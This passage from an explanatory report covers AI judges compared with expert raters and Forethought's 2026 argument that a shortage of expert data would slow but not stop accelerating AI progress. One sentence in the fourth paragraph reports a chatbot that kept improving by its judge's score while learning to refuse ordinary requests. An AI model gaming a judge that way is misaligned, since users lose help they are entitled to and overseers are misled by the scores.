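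An AI judge may match specialists closely because it shares people's biases, such as a preference for longer answers, or poorly because the specialists disagree among themselves, so the match alone doesn't prove whether the judge is right.

### Whether progress has to wait for experts

If AI could learn without human experts, developers might eventually need very little of the expensive data described in earlier sections. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a shortage of expert data would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. The argument covers all training data, not just comparisons.

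Developers currently improve their data by drawing on experts' knowledge. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking for longer or by creating hard tasks whose answers it can check. Forethought accepts that this will be harder but expects the difficulty to slow every later stage by about the same proportion. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they will take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still speeds up.

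This depends on the delay staying roughly proportional. If good work becomes harder to recognise as it gets more advanced, the delay could grow at each stage. Multiplying the same stage lengths of 12, 6 and 3 months by 1.5, 3 and 6 makes every stage last 18 months, so progress no longer accelerates. Extra thinking may not help if the AI can't tell whether its new answer is better than the old one. For example, Liu and colleagues' chatbot improved steadily according to its judge while it was learning to refuse ordinary requests.

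Forethought's argument is more convincing for AI research than for most other work, because AI researchers can often run an experiment and measure the result. But Forethought concedes that a lack of data could still significantly delay the full automation of AI research. Developers have plenty of code to train on but far fewer examples of good research taste, such as knowing which experiment is worth running.

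For other jobs, Forethought expects AI to learn efficiently from records of people at work. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Those recordings would show what a lawyer or a therapist did, but often not whether it was right. Finding that out would still require expert judgement or waiting to see the results.
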